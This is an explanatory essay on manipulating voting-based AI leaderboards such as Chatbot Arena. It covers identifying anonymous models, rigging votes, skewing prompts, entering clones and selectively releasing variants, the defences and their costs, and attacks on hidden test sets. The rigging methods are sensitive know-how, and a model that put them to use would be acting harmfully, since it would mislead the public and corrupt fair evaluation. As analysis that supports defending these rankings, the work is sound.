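Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose team included developers of Chatbot Arena, as the site was then called, tried to identify 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The simplest method was to ask "Who are you?", which revealed the family or maker of each model more than 90% of the time. This rarely helps an attacker, because the arena discards votes if an answer mentions a model's name.

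A better method uses ordinary prompts. The researchers chose a prompt, collected 50 answers to it from each model, and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. The classifier predicted whether a new answer to the same prompt came from a target model. On everyday English prompts it was right 92–96% of the time. With the best prompts, such as maths questions or requests in another language, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Random guessing would have been 50% accurate, and using only the length of the answer was roughly 70% accurate.

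This accuracy depends partly on the attacker choosing the prompt. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise ten models from answers to prompts that other visitors wrote. They identified most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with over 80% precision. For three proprietary models, precision was only 40–50%, compared with 25% for guessing.

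An arena could therefore supply the prompts itself, but this would do little to stop attackers from identifying image generators. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) compared images from 19 models with several they had generated from the same prompts. They identified the right model 87% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 99% with prompts chosen to help tell the models apart.

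A developer promoting its own model has the easiest task, because it can identify the model's answers by comparing the arena's answers with its own records of what the model has written.

### How many false votes it takes

To find out what an attacker could do with this ability, Huang and colleagues built an offline copy of the leaderboard from 1.67 million real votes. They then added false votes from an attacker who could recognise the target model with 95% accuracy and skipped any battle that didn't seem to involve it.

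| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target seldom appears. With 129 models and two in each battle, any one model appears in about one battle in 65. With the 427 models on Arena's list in November 2026, it would be about one in 214 if the site picked models evenly. In practice, newly released models appear more often, so an attacker needs fewer prompts to find them.

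The attacker also has the same base-rate problem as a spam detector. In 45,000 battles the target appears about 700 times. A detector with 95% accuracy catches about 660 of those appearances, but it also wrongly flags more than 2,000 of the other battles. The vote counts in the table closely match the target's real appearances, so they probably leave out the votes an attacker would cast by mistake. Those votes would be spread over many models and have little effect on the target's rank, but they would make the attack easier to detect.

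A model's score depends mostly on its own battles, so a large number of votes across the whole leaderboard offers less protection than one might expect. In the simulation, the leader had 14,514 votes and lost first place after 557 hostile ones. The third-ranked model had 77,509 votes and dropped one place after 3,125 hostile ones.

The number of false votes needed to overtake a model also depends on the gap in scores. In November 2026 the runner-up on Arena trailed the leader by 7 points, the difference between winning 50% and 51% of votes against the same opponents. A model that had won half of 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents would need just over 200 false wins to raise its share to 51%. After 100,000 battles, it would need about 2,000.

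### How a vote can help a model that isn't in the battle

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes nearly every prompt. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient approach that also uses votes on battles between other models.

It works because the Bradley-Terry method estimates all the strengths together. The best-fitting strengths are those at which every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

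wins of model i = sum over all opponents j of (battles between i and j) × Pr(i beats j)

If a false vote raises model A's strength, the formula predicts fewer wins for every model that has faced A. Their actual wins haven't changed, so the software has to raise their strengths too. That in turn affects the strengths of the models they have faced.

Imagine four models in a chain. The target, T, has faced only A. A has also faced B, and B has also faced T's rival, R. Their leads add up along the chain:

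T's lead over R = T's lead over A + A's lead over B + B's lead over R

Suppose models T and A have equal ratings, models B and R have equal ratings, and A has won 45 of its 100 votes against B. T then trails R by 35 points. Ten false votes for A against B bring A's record to 55 out of 110, and T's rating becomes equal to R's, although neither T nor R was in those ten battles.

On a real arena, each model has faced many others, so one false vote has a much smaller effect on T, but the effects add up. Min and colleagues simulated 20,000 false votes on a leaderboard of 129 models, using about 1.7 million real votes. When the attacker knew every model's identity and voted falsely only in the target's battles, six target models rose by an average of four places. When the attacker used every battle, they rose by about ten. In a further test, the target gained about five places even though it never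 appeared at all.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 existing votes and a classifier to identify which models had written the answers. The average gain was five places when the attacker had the full voting history and three when the attacker had only the published scores. Publishing the votes lets outsiders check a ranking, but it also makes the ranking easier to attack.

Fleisig and colleagues tested similar attacks on a newer dataset of just over 100,000 votes and 55 models, adding as many as 10,000 false votes. The best strategy raised one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than 10. Every model below second place could gain at least one place, and gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The main results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

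They link the weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks lower. Voters can help their favourite by insincerely ranking its closest rival last. An arena voter can do much the same by voting against the rival whenever it appears, whichever model it faces.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, which they varied from 25% to 200% of its original size. If this held for the 9.2 million votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, the 2% share that raised a model two or three places would be about 185,000 votes. But Arena's dataset is far larger than any they tested, and the share needed depends heavily on the model. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, false votes equal to 0.04% of the total were enough to move the second-ranked model into first place.

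### What each defence costs the attacker

Huang and colleagues worked out defences with the arena's developers and compared them by their effect on the cost of an attack:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × cost per action + cost of building the detector

An action is a prompt or a vote, and the number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the limit per account. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the detector. Huang and colleagues put this cost at $440 at most, for collecting answers to 200 prompts at $2.20 each. The arena already had some defences, so this figure was not the actual cost of attacking it.

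**Rate limits and logins** together would force an attacker to use many accounts. If each account could submit only 50 prompts, the attack that moved a model from second to first would need 900 accounts. Requiring a login gives each account a price, which depends on what the arena accepts as proof of identity. If it accepted ready-made X accounts at the 1.3 euro cents mentioned earlier, 900 would cost about €12. A phone number would probably cost more. Huang and colleagues didn't estimate the price of an account, and they warn that people may use the arena differently when they are no longer anonymous.

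With a **CAPTCHA**, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, attackers have to pay a solving service for every action. The burden is proportional to the number of prompts, so it is much heavier for an attacker who submits 65 prompts for every useful vote than for an honest visitor.

**Ignoring repeated prompts** looks like the strongest defence if an attacker has to build a new detector for each prompt. At $2.20 each, detectors for 45,000 prompts would cost about $99,000. But an attacker could avoid much of that cost with a single classifier that also works on new prompts. Min and colleagues trained one to tell 25 models apart, then tested it on answers that three of them gave on the arena. For prompts that weren't in the training data, it named the right model in 161 of 180 cases.

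**Screening voters** means looking for people whose votes are unlike everyone else's. Huang and colleagues proposed a score for each voter:

score = −2 × (ln Pr(vote 1) + ln Pr(vote 2) + ...)

Here Pr is the probability that an ordinary voter would make that choice. A vote with a probability of 60% adds about 1 to the score, and one with a probability of 10% adds 4.6. The arena would simulate many ordinary voters and flag anyone whose score fell in the top 1% of the simulated scores.

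The test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without their target, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles, because most of their votes looked normal. Min and colleagues similarly found that an attacker who cast normal votes about 20% of the time lowered the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the gain in rank.

Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly wrong scores, so that attackers who copied the ranking would also copy its errors and could be detected that way. Adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to catch but also put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site whose product is the ranking.

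Voter screening also has little evidence to work with, because the 1.67 million votes in the dataset came from 477,322 users, about 3.5 each. If an attacker spreads false votes that thinly, each account is hard to tell from an ordinary visitor with unusual taste. If the arena applied the 1% threshold to everyone, it would flag roughly 4,800 honest users. Lockstep detection, which looks for accounts that repeatedly act together, might do better when an attacker reuses accounts.

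**Filtering out surprising votes** doesn't require identifying anyone. Min and colleagues discarded a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% predicted chance of winning. This reduced the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. But the filter would also discard honest votes. If A really beats B 75% of the time, it would delete every vote for B, and A would appear to beat B every time.

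Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing visitors from viewing many battles without voting. This would stop attackers from skipping battles that don't involve their target, but they could vote normally in those battles instead. In simulations by Min and colleagues, attackers who voted normally raised their target as many places with 20,000 votes as those who skipped.

None of these defences would stop a wealthy attacker from hiring real people to vote. Huang and colleagues accept this and aim only to make an attack more expensive. The defences would probably deter a lone prankster with a script, but a company that stands to gain millions from a better rank could afford most of the costs above.

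### When every vote is honest

Someone can also promote a model without casting any false votes, by submitting prompts of the kind it is unusually good at and voting for whichever answer is better. They don't have to identify which model wrote which answer, because the target will tend to win when it appears.

To test this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each of the 55 models ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of real battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama model went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. As few as 500 added prompts could change a model's rank. When they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content instead of language, models rose by up to 14 places.

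The language results are probably too high. A language needed only 20 battles to be considered, and with so few, a model can come out on top by luck. Copying those battles thousands of times also copies the luck, whereas new prompts in the same language would give a more typical result. The study's own analysis fits this explanation, since models tended to gain more places when their best language had fewer battles. This objection applies less to the results for broader traits.

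As with #ModiMeinHaiDum, screening out dishonest people doesn't correct the distortion here, because each vote is a sincere and reasonable judgement of the two answers. A test based on the overall ranking might detect that these voters favour one model unusually often. But if that model really is better in Hungarian, the test would also flag ordinary Hungarian speakers.

The arena can instead change how much each kind of prompt counts. Suppose a model wins 80% of its Hungarian battles and 45% of its English ones. At first, 1,000 of its 100,000 battles are in Hungarian. Its supporters then add 10,000 Hungarian battles.

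| How the arena combines the languages | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every battle equally | 45.4% | 48.5% |
| Gives each language equal weight | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Fixes Hungarian at 1% and English at 99% | 45.4% | 45.4% |

If every battle counts equally, the campaign raises the model's score by about 22 points against the same opponents. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place on Arena from fifteenth. The extra prompts have no effect with either kind of weighting.

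Fleisig and colleagues recommend grouping prompts and weighting the groups evenly, which prevents any one group from dominating. But in the table's example, even weights treat Hungarian as half of all use, which raises the model's win rate to 62.5% without any cheating. They also make false votes in small groups much more powerful. The example originally had 99 English battles for every Hungarian one, so each Hungarian vote would count 99 times as much as an English vote. Fixed weights that match real use avoid both problems, but the arena would need a measure of real use that its visitors can't distort.

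Any weighting also protects only against skew in the categories that the arena's operators anticipated. If they balance languages, supporters can still choose a favourable subject within English. Fleisig and colleagues propose a more general method that would measure how similar prompts and answers are and reduce the effect of adding more battles like those already in the data. It wouldn't require fixed categories, but they have only described it mathematically and haven't tested it.

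### Two votes that decided first place

Rankings near the top can be fragile even without an attack. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so their software estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking to confirm the change.

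In an older Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both removed votes were losses by the second-place version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Surprising results like these have the most influence because a vote changes a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.05 and a loss by 0.95, so one loss has 19 times the effect of one win. The filter that Min and colleagues tested would probably have deleted both surprising votes, although the people who cast them may have been honest.

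The other datasets were less sensitive, but in all except MT-bench, removing about 0.25% of the votes or games, or less, was still enough:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
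| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, which may be why its ranking was more stable. It also compared only six models, and wider gaps between scores make a ranking harder to overturn.

These figures assume the worst possible choice of votes to remove, whereas losing two random votes would almost never matter. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but could have a similar effect by adding equally surprising losses for the leader. The basketball result suggests that rankings are this sensitive mainly because of a near-tie at the top, which can happen in any competition. Removing two votes changed which version of GPT-4 came first, but could not have put a poor model there.

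### Has anyone rigged a live arena?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of vote rigging on an AI arena. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's developers said in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The attacks described above were all simulated, partly because rigging the real ranking would have misled the public.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Turkish trend attacks left a public record of deletions, but a false vote on an arena looks like any other. In simulations, some attackers passed the tests meant to catch them. Influencing the choice of prompts would be even harder to prove, because a model's fans may submit the prompts it handles best without meaning to cheat.

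When the paper came out, the arena had rate limits, software to block bots and a system for detecting malicious voters, and it was adding a login and a CAPTCHA. Its defences may have changed since then. Visitors can vote as often as they like, but Arena may not count every vote.

People with no connection to an AI company also have a reason to cheat, because they can bet on the ranking. Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket, an online prediction market, was using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard to settle bets on which company would have the top model at the end of January. Struct's *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31* lists a contract that would pay out if one company's model had the highest score at noon, New York time, on the last day of 2025. That contract had 531 traders and a trading volume of $447,000, and another, in Struct's *will deepseek have a 1 ai model this year*,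 had 554 traders and a volume of $345,000.

Trading volume is much larger than what any one person could win, and there is no evidence that these traders rigged votes. But the contracts make small changes in score valuable, because a one-point lead decides the bet even if it is well within the margin of error. False votes also only have to last until the market checks the leaderboard, so removing them a week later would probably not change the payout.

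## What can a developer gain by entering many models?

A developer can climb an arena's ranking without any dishonest votes if it controls several of the competitors. It can test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best-scoring one, which is called selective release. It can enter clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model, as separate public competitors. Or it can enter a different model that often beats a particular rival, which lowers the rival's score. Selective release and clones both exploit luck in the voting, which has less effect as votes accumulate. Entering a different model can keep the rival's score lower even after many votes if that model really beats the rival unusually often.

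### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

If a developer tests ten equally good variants, their scores will still differ because different visitors judge them on different prompts. After about 1,200 votes against similar models, each score has a standard error of 10 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. Similarly, if ten people each toss a coin 100 times, the luckiest will typically get about 58 heads.

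The general formula is

average luck of the best = standard error × c

where c is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. Because c grows so slowly, going from ten variants to 50 adds only about 7 points.

Fresh votes correct the error. The developer chose the winner partly because its first votes were lucky, but votes that arrive after the choice are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If the arena pools the old votes with the new ones, then roughly

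remaining luck = initial luck × private votes / (private votes + fresh votes)

With a standard error of 10 points in the private test, the average error in the winner's score is:

| Equal variants tested | Private votes only | After as many fresh votes | After three times as many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 | 6 |

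Adding as many new votes as there were private votes halves the error, and discarding the private votes removes it. These errors are large compared with the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena.

Some luck of this kind affects every leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours the lucky ones even if each developer enters one model and tests it once. Selective release gives a developer more chances at a lucky score.

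A developer's variants are rarely all equally good. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The highest-scoring of ten variants will look about 34 points better than the average one, and about four-fifths of that lead will be real. Fresh votes would remove only the other 7 points or so. The more the variants truly differ, the more private testing helps the developer find a better model.

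### Meta's 27 variants and the argument with Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post marking 3 million votes, reports more than 300 such tests and more than 400 public models.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out who had entered the unnamed models on Arena. They collected random battles between January and March 2025, asked the unnamed models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They found 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, Meta had 43. The start-up Reka had one variant, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them,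 but Arena did not dispute them in its reply.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. The study grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when they asked Arena why one of Cohere's models was appearing in so few battles.

To test what a developer could gain, the team submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since two identical models with intervals that wide would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer could still benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher score.

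The team also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which did well in the company's own tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

The size of the gain is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

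The two sides were measuring different things. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the first simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. The formula above supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would look about 14 points too good, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. Luck alone would add 50 points to the best of 20 only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences. Singh and colleagues had to assume how large those differences were because they could not see the private scores. Arena had the scores it needed to settle the question.

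Arena called the boost "minimal", which is fair for a model in the middle of the list but not for one near the top, where the leader was only 7 points ahead.

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Both accounts could be largely true if Arena accepted everyone who asked but few developers knew to ask.

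Each variant also collects prompts from Arena's visitors. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Over the longer period that Singh and colleagues studied, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Arena objected to a claim that open models had received less than 9%, and put their share at 41%. The two figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of "open". In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, or nearly 39% together.

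Such prompts may be valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure how much a model would gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena's (98.6%), but a correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena's prompts would gain as much on both.

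The rest of the argument is about fairness, and better measurements would not resolve it. Arena thinks helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues accept there are good reasons for private tests, but they want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. In one of their simulations, a developer with the weaker family of models came out ahead because it could choose among several variants, while its competitor entered only one.

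Arena has the stronger argument about accuracy, provided fresh votes decide the final score. If voters really do prefer the chosen variant, it deserves its rank. But an accurate ranking can still come from an uneven contest between companies. The developer with 27 variants had 27 chances to find one that voters liked, and volunteers supplied the votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the rules since

In April 2025 Arena's users began asking questions about Llama 4 Maverick, a model Meta had just released. The version on the leaderboard was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena's statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for people to examine and said it would add the version Meta had published for download.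 It also said that Meta had interpreted the leaderboard's rules in a way Arena did not expect, and that Arena would change those rules.

More votes would not have fixed this problem, because they would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the experimental version, and readers wanted to know about the model they could download. It is not known whether the experimental version was one of the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues counted.

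Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, deals with both luck and mismatched versions. A developer may still test several variants of an unreleased model, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant gets an anonymous label and stays in the arena until the developer withdraws it or it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000, and typically more). Arena then shares the results privately with the developer. By the earlier formula, the luckiest of 50 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each would score about 25 points too high.

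If the developer later releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it since the release. Arena has used this label since 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had proposed a narrower rule in its reply to Singh and colleagues, under which it would mark a score only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and would remove the mark after 2,000 new votes.

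The policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the private votes still count afterwards, and both affect how much error remains. If Arena added 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 private ones, 60% of the initial luck would remain, or between 6 and 7 of the 11 points in Arena's own estimate. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did on 12 July 2026, when it limited the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July. The changelog gives no reason.

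To prevent another case like Maverick, Arena requires a developer that puts a model on the leaderboard shortly before its release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and to make the model public within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

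Arena has therefore partly corrected for lucky scores, but has not adopted the main demands for fairness. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants, lets developers withdraw unreleased ones, and does not require anyone to publish how many they tested. Only 20% of battles have to be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that appears to be newer, keeps these rules.

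### Clones as extra lottery tickets

A developer can use clones without private testing, by publicly entering identical copies of a model under different names. Each copy collects its own votes and so has its own chance of a lucky score, and the developer benefits if any of them ranks highly. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

Imagine ten developers with one model each, all equally good. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, there are 14 equal competitors and that developer owns five, so its chance rises to 36%. In general, with n developers and k copies,

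chance of coming first = k / (k + n − 1)

Adding a copy also changes the other models' battles, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. The benefit of having another chance at the top spot then outweighs it. On average, a developer gains by adding another copy of any model that has a real chance of topping a leaderboard it cares about, as long as it wasn't already sure to win.

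A simulation of Arena votes estimated the gains by treating the published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and adding one to five clones of each model. In the Coding, Expert and Multiturn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single clone raised the best copy of some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. Models in crowded parts of the list gained most, because a few points gained by chance moved them past many competitors, while the very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

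These simulations assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the problem comes from luck alone and would disappear with unlimited votes.

It is hard to ban clones directly. Arena usually can't inspect the inner workings of a company's private model, and a developer could alter each copy slightly to disguise it. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a rule that works without identifying clones, called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer must list its own models from best to worst. The arena calculates scores as usual, then adjusts them:

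corrected score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its developer listed above it

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model whose true score is 1,500 and lists copy 1 above copy 2. By luck, one copy scores 1,510 and the other 1,490.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Developer's best score now | Best score under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
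| 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,490 |

Under the current system, the developer always gets the lucky 1,510. Under the proposed rule, copy 2 can never finish above copy 1, so in the second case the arena cuts copy 2's score to 1,490. The developer's best score is then always copy 1's. That score averages 1,500, the same as if the developer had entered only one copy, because it had to choose copy 1 before it knew which copy would be lucky.

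The mathematical guarantee is approximate. It measures a developer's success by its chances of having the top model on the leaderboards it cares about, weighted by their importance to it. For any margin, however small, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer that enters each distinct model once could gain at most that margin by adding any number of clones. The guarantee holds even if the developer lists its models in the wrong order.

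It also rests on several assumptions:

- Votes are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model, with no groups of voters who have different tastes.
- Every pair of models gets the same number of votes.
- The difference in strength between any two models stays within a fixed limit.
- Developers enter all their models and submit their lists before the voting starts.

The last assumption is the furthest from how Arena works, since new models arrive there every week. A developer could enter one copy, wait for its score, and if the score is low, enter another copy and list it above the first. The old copy's score would not cap the new one's, so the developer could keep adding copies until one scored high by luck. Arena can't simply forbid developers from listing a new model first, because new models often are better. Hays and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

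The rule could also hurt honest developers. Suppose a company has a strong private model and a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. If the private model scores low by chance, the rule may also lower the downloadable model's score and knock it out of first place among open models. The company could prevent this by dishonestly listing the downloadable model above the private one. A leaderboard could instead apply the correction separately within each ranking, so that the private model can't affect the ranking of open ones. It could also ignore the developer's list when the votes clearly separate two models, which would also limit the harm from honest mistakes.

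When developers in the simulations listed their models correctly, the rule reduced the average gain from cloning to about zero, though a few models still gained up to two places. It also brought the overall ranking closer to the true order. This improvement in the ranking remained when the developers' lists contained moderate errors and disappeared only when the errors were very large. The rule is promising, but Arena's published policies do not include it, and the tests used simulated votes.

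### Entering a model that hurts a rival

A developer can also gain by entering a model that has no chance of ranking first. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks models in order of average win rate. A new model that does unusually well against one competitor therefore lowers that competitor's standing.

Suppose model A wins 50% of its votes on average against ten opponents, and model B wins 52%, so B ranks higher. Someone then adds model C, which loses to A 70% of the time but beats B 60% of the time. A's average rises to 51.8% and B's falls to 50.9%, so A now ranks higher, even though the models and people's opinions of their answers haven't changed.

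This can happen only if the votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model, for example because one model's style looks especially good beside B's answers, or if a model gets a lucky run of votes. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right and there were enough votes, a stronger model would do better against every opponent.

Fleisig and colleagues call the tactic "strategic nomination" and tested it on the same 55 models as their vote-rigging attacks. For each target model, they searched for the competitor that would help it most if duplicated, then added up to ten copies of that competitor. Most gains were between one and seven places, but one model rose from 19th to fourth.

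After adding the copies, they also added battles with prompts chosen to be in the target's best language. One model rose 45 places, nearly the full length of the list, and nine rose more than ten.

The largest gains are probably overestimated because, as in the language experiment, copying past battles also copied any luck in them. Ten copies are also a big addition to a list of 55 models, equivalent to adding about 78 to the 427 on Arena's main text leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on a live leaderboard.

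Models affect one another's ranks even when nobody intends it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models moved by one to four places relative to one another. Removing Anthropic's Claude models had the largest effect, partly because they had been in so many battles. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced some, but not all, of the movement.

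One possible defence gives less weight to wins by models that rank poorly. A win by the top model counts fully, a win by the second-ranked model counts half, and a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth. If someone adds weak models to beat a rival, their wins do the rival less harm. The idea comes from elections. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and Nauru has used a version with these fractions. Studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite found that adding candidates tactically seemed much less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati.

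On the arena data, this weighting cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It therefore limits the largest jumps without making the tactic less useful for a typical model. Its effects on vote rigging and on the overall quality of the ranking have not been tested.

Restricting which models each developer can enter may be more practical. Fleisig and colleagues suggest preventing anyone from submitting many similar models at once. Arena's newer policy limits the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which should keep developers from entering copies of someone else's model. Developers could still enter weak models of their own, and companies often have ordinary reasons to do so, such as offering a cheaper or faster option.

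## How much can repeated submissions learn from a hidden test?

A developer can extract information from a fixed test by submitting repeatedly, even though there are no voters to fool. Many organisers use a hidden test set, which means they keep the questions, or at least the answers, from entrants. But entrants still see their scores, and each score reveals a little about the answers.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no questions and the platform reports each submission's exact score. An entrant submits a full set of answers, then changes the answer to question 1 and submits again. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. Repeating this for every question would reveal the answer key in 4,001 submissions.

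Rounding the scores would prevent this trick from working, because one answer changes the score by only 0.025 percentage points. But in *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that works even when scores are rounded fairly coarsely, and it gives results much sooner.

### Scoring 57% without reading the questions

The attack has four steps:

1. Fill in a number of answer sheets at random, without looking at the questions.
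2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Throw away the sheets that scored below half.
4. For each question, give the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

On 4,000 questions, a sheet of random answers scores 50% on average, typically give or take about 0.8 points. If the attacker submits 400 sheets and keeps the 200 or so that score above half, those will average 50.6%. Each sheet kept then has a 50.6% chance of being right on any one question, but the majority answer across all 200 is right about 57% of the time. The luckiest single sheet would have scored only about 52%.

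With n questions and k submissions, as long as k is well below n,

expected gain ≈ 22.5 points × √(k / n)

So 100 submissions gain about 3.6 points and 1,000 gain about 11. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). The figure of 22.5 comes from treating the scores as normally distributed.

The attacker scored 57% by partly recovering one answer key, but learned nothing about the task and would still be guessing on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this with 12,000 questions, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The combined sheet did well on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000.

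An honest developer can do a milder version of this by accident. Someone who tries hundreds of small changes to a model and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that help only on this test's questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. It can inflate a score more than picking the luckiest of several variants on an arena, because the developer combines many small chance gains in one model.

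### The Ladder

The attack depends on getting a new score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, withholds most of them:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the software calculates its accuracy on the hidden test but does not show it.
3. If that accuracy beats the entrant's displayed best by more than the margin, the software rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and displays it as the new best.
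4. Otherwise, it displays the old best again.

If an entrant's displayed best is 80% and their next model scores 80.7%, the display stays at 80%. If the model after that scores 81.4%, the display changes to 81%.

With a one-point margin, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many models the entrant submits. Random answer sheets would change it far less often, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach.

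Blum and Hardt define the error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed best score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. They prove that with a suitable margin, it is very likely that

error ≤ constant × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

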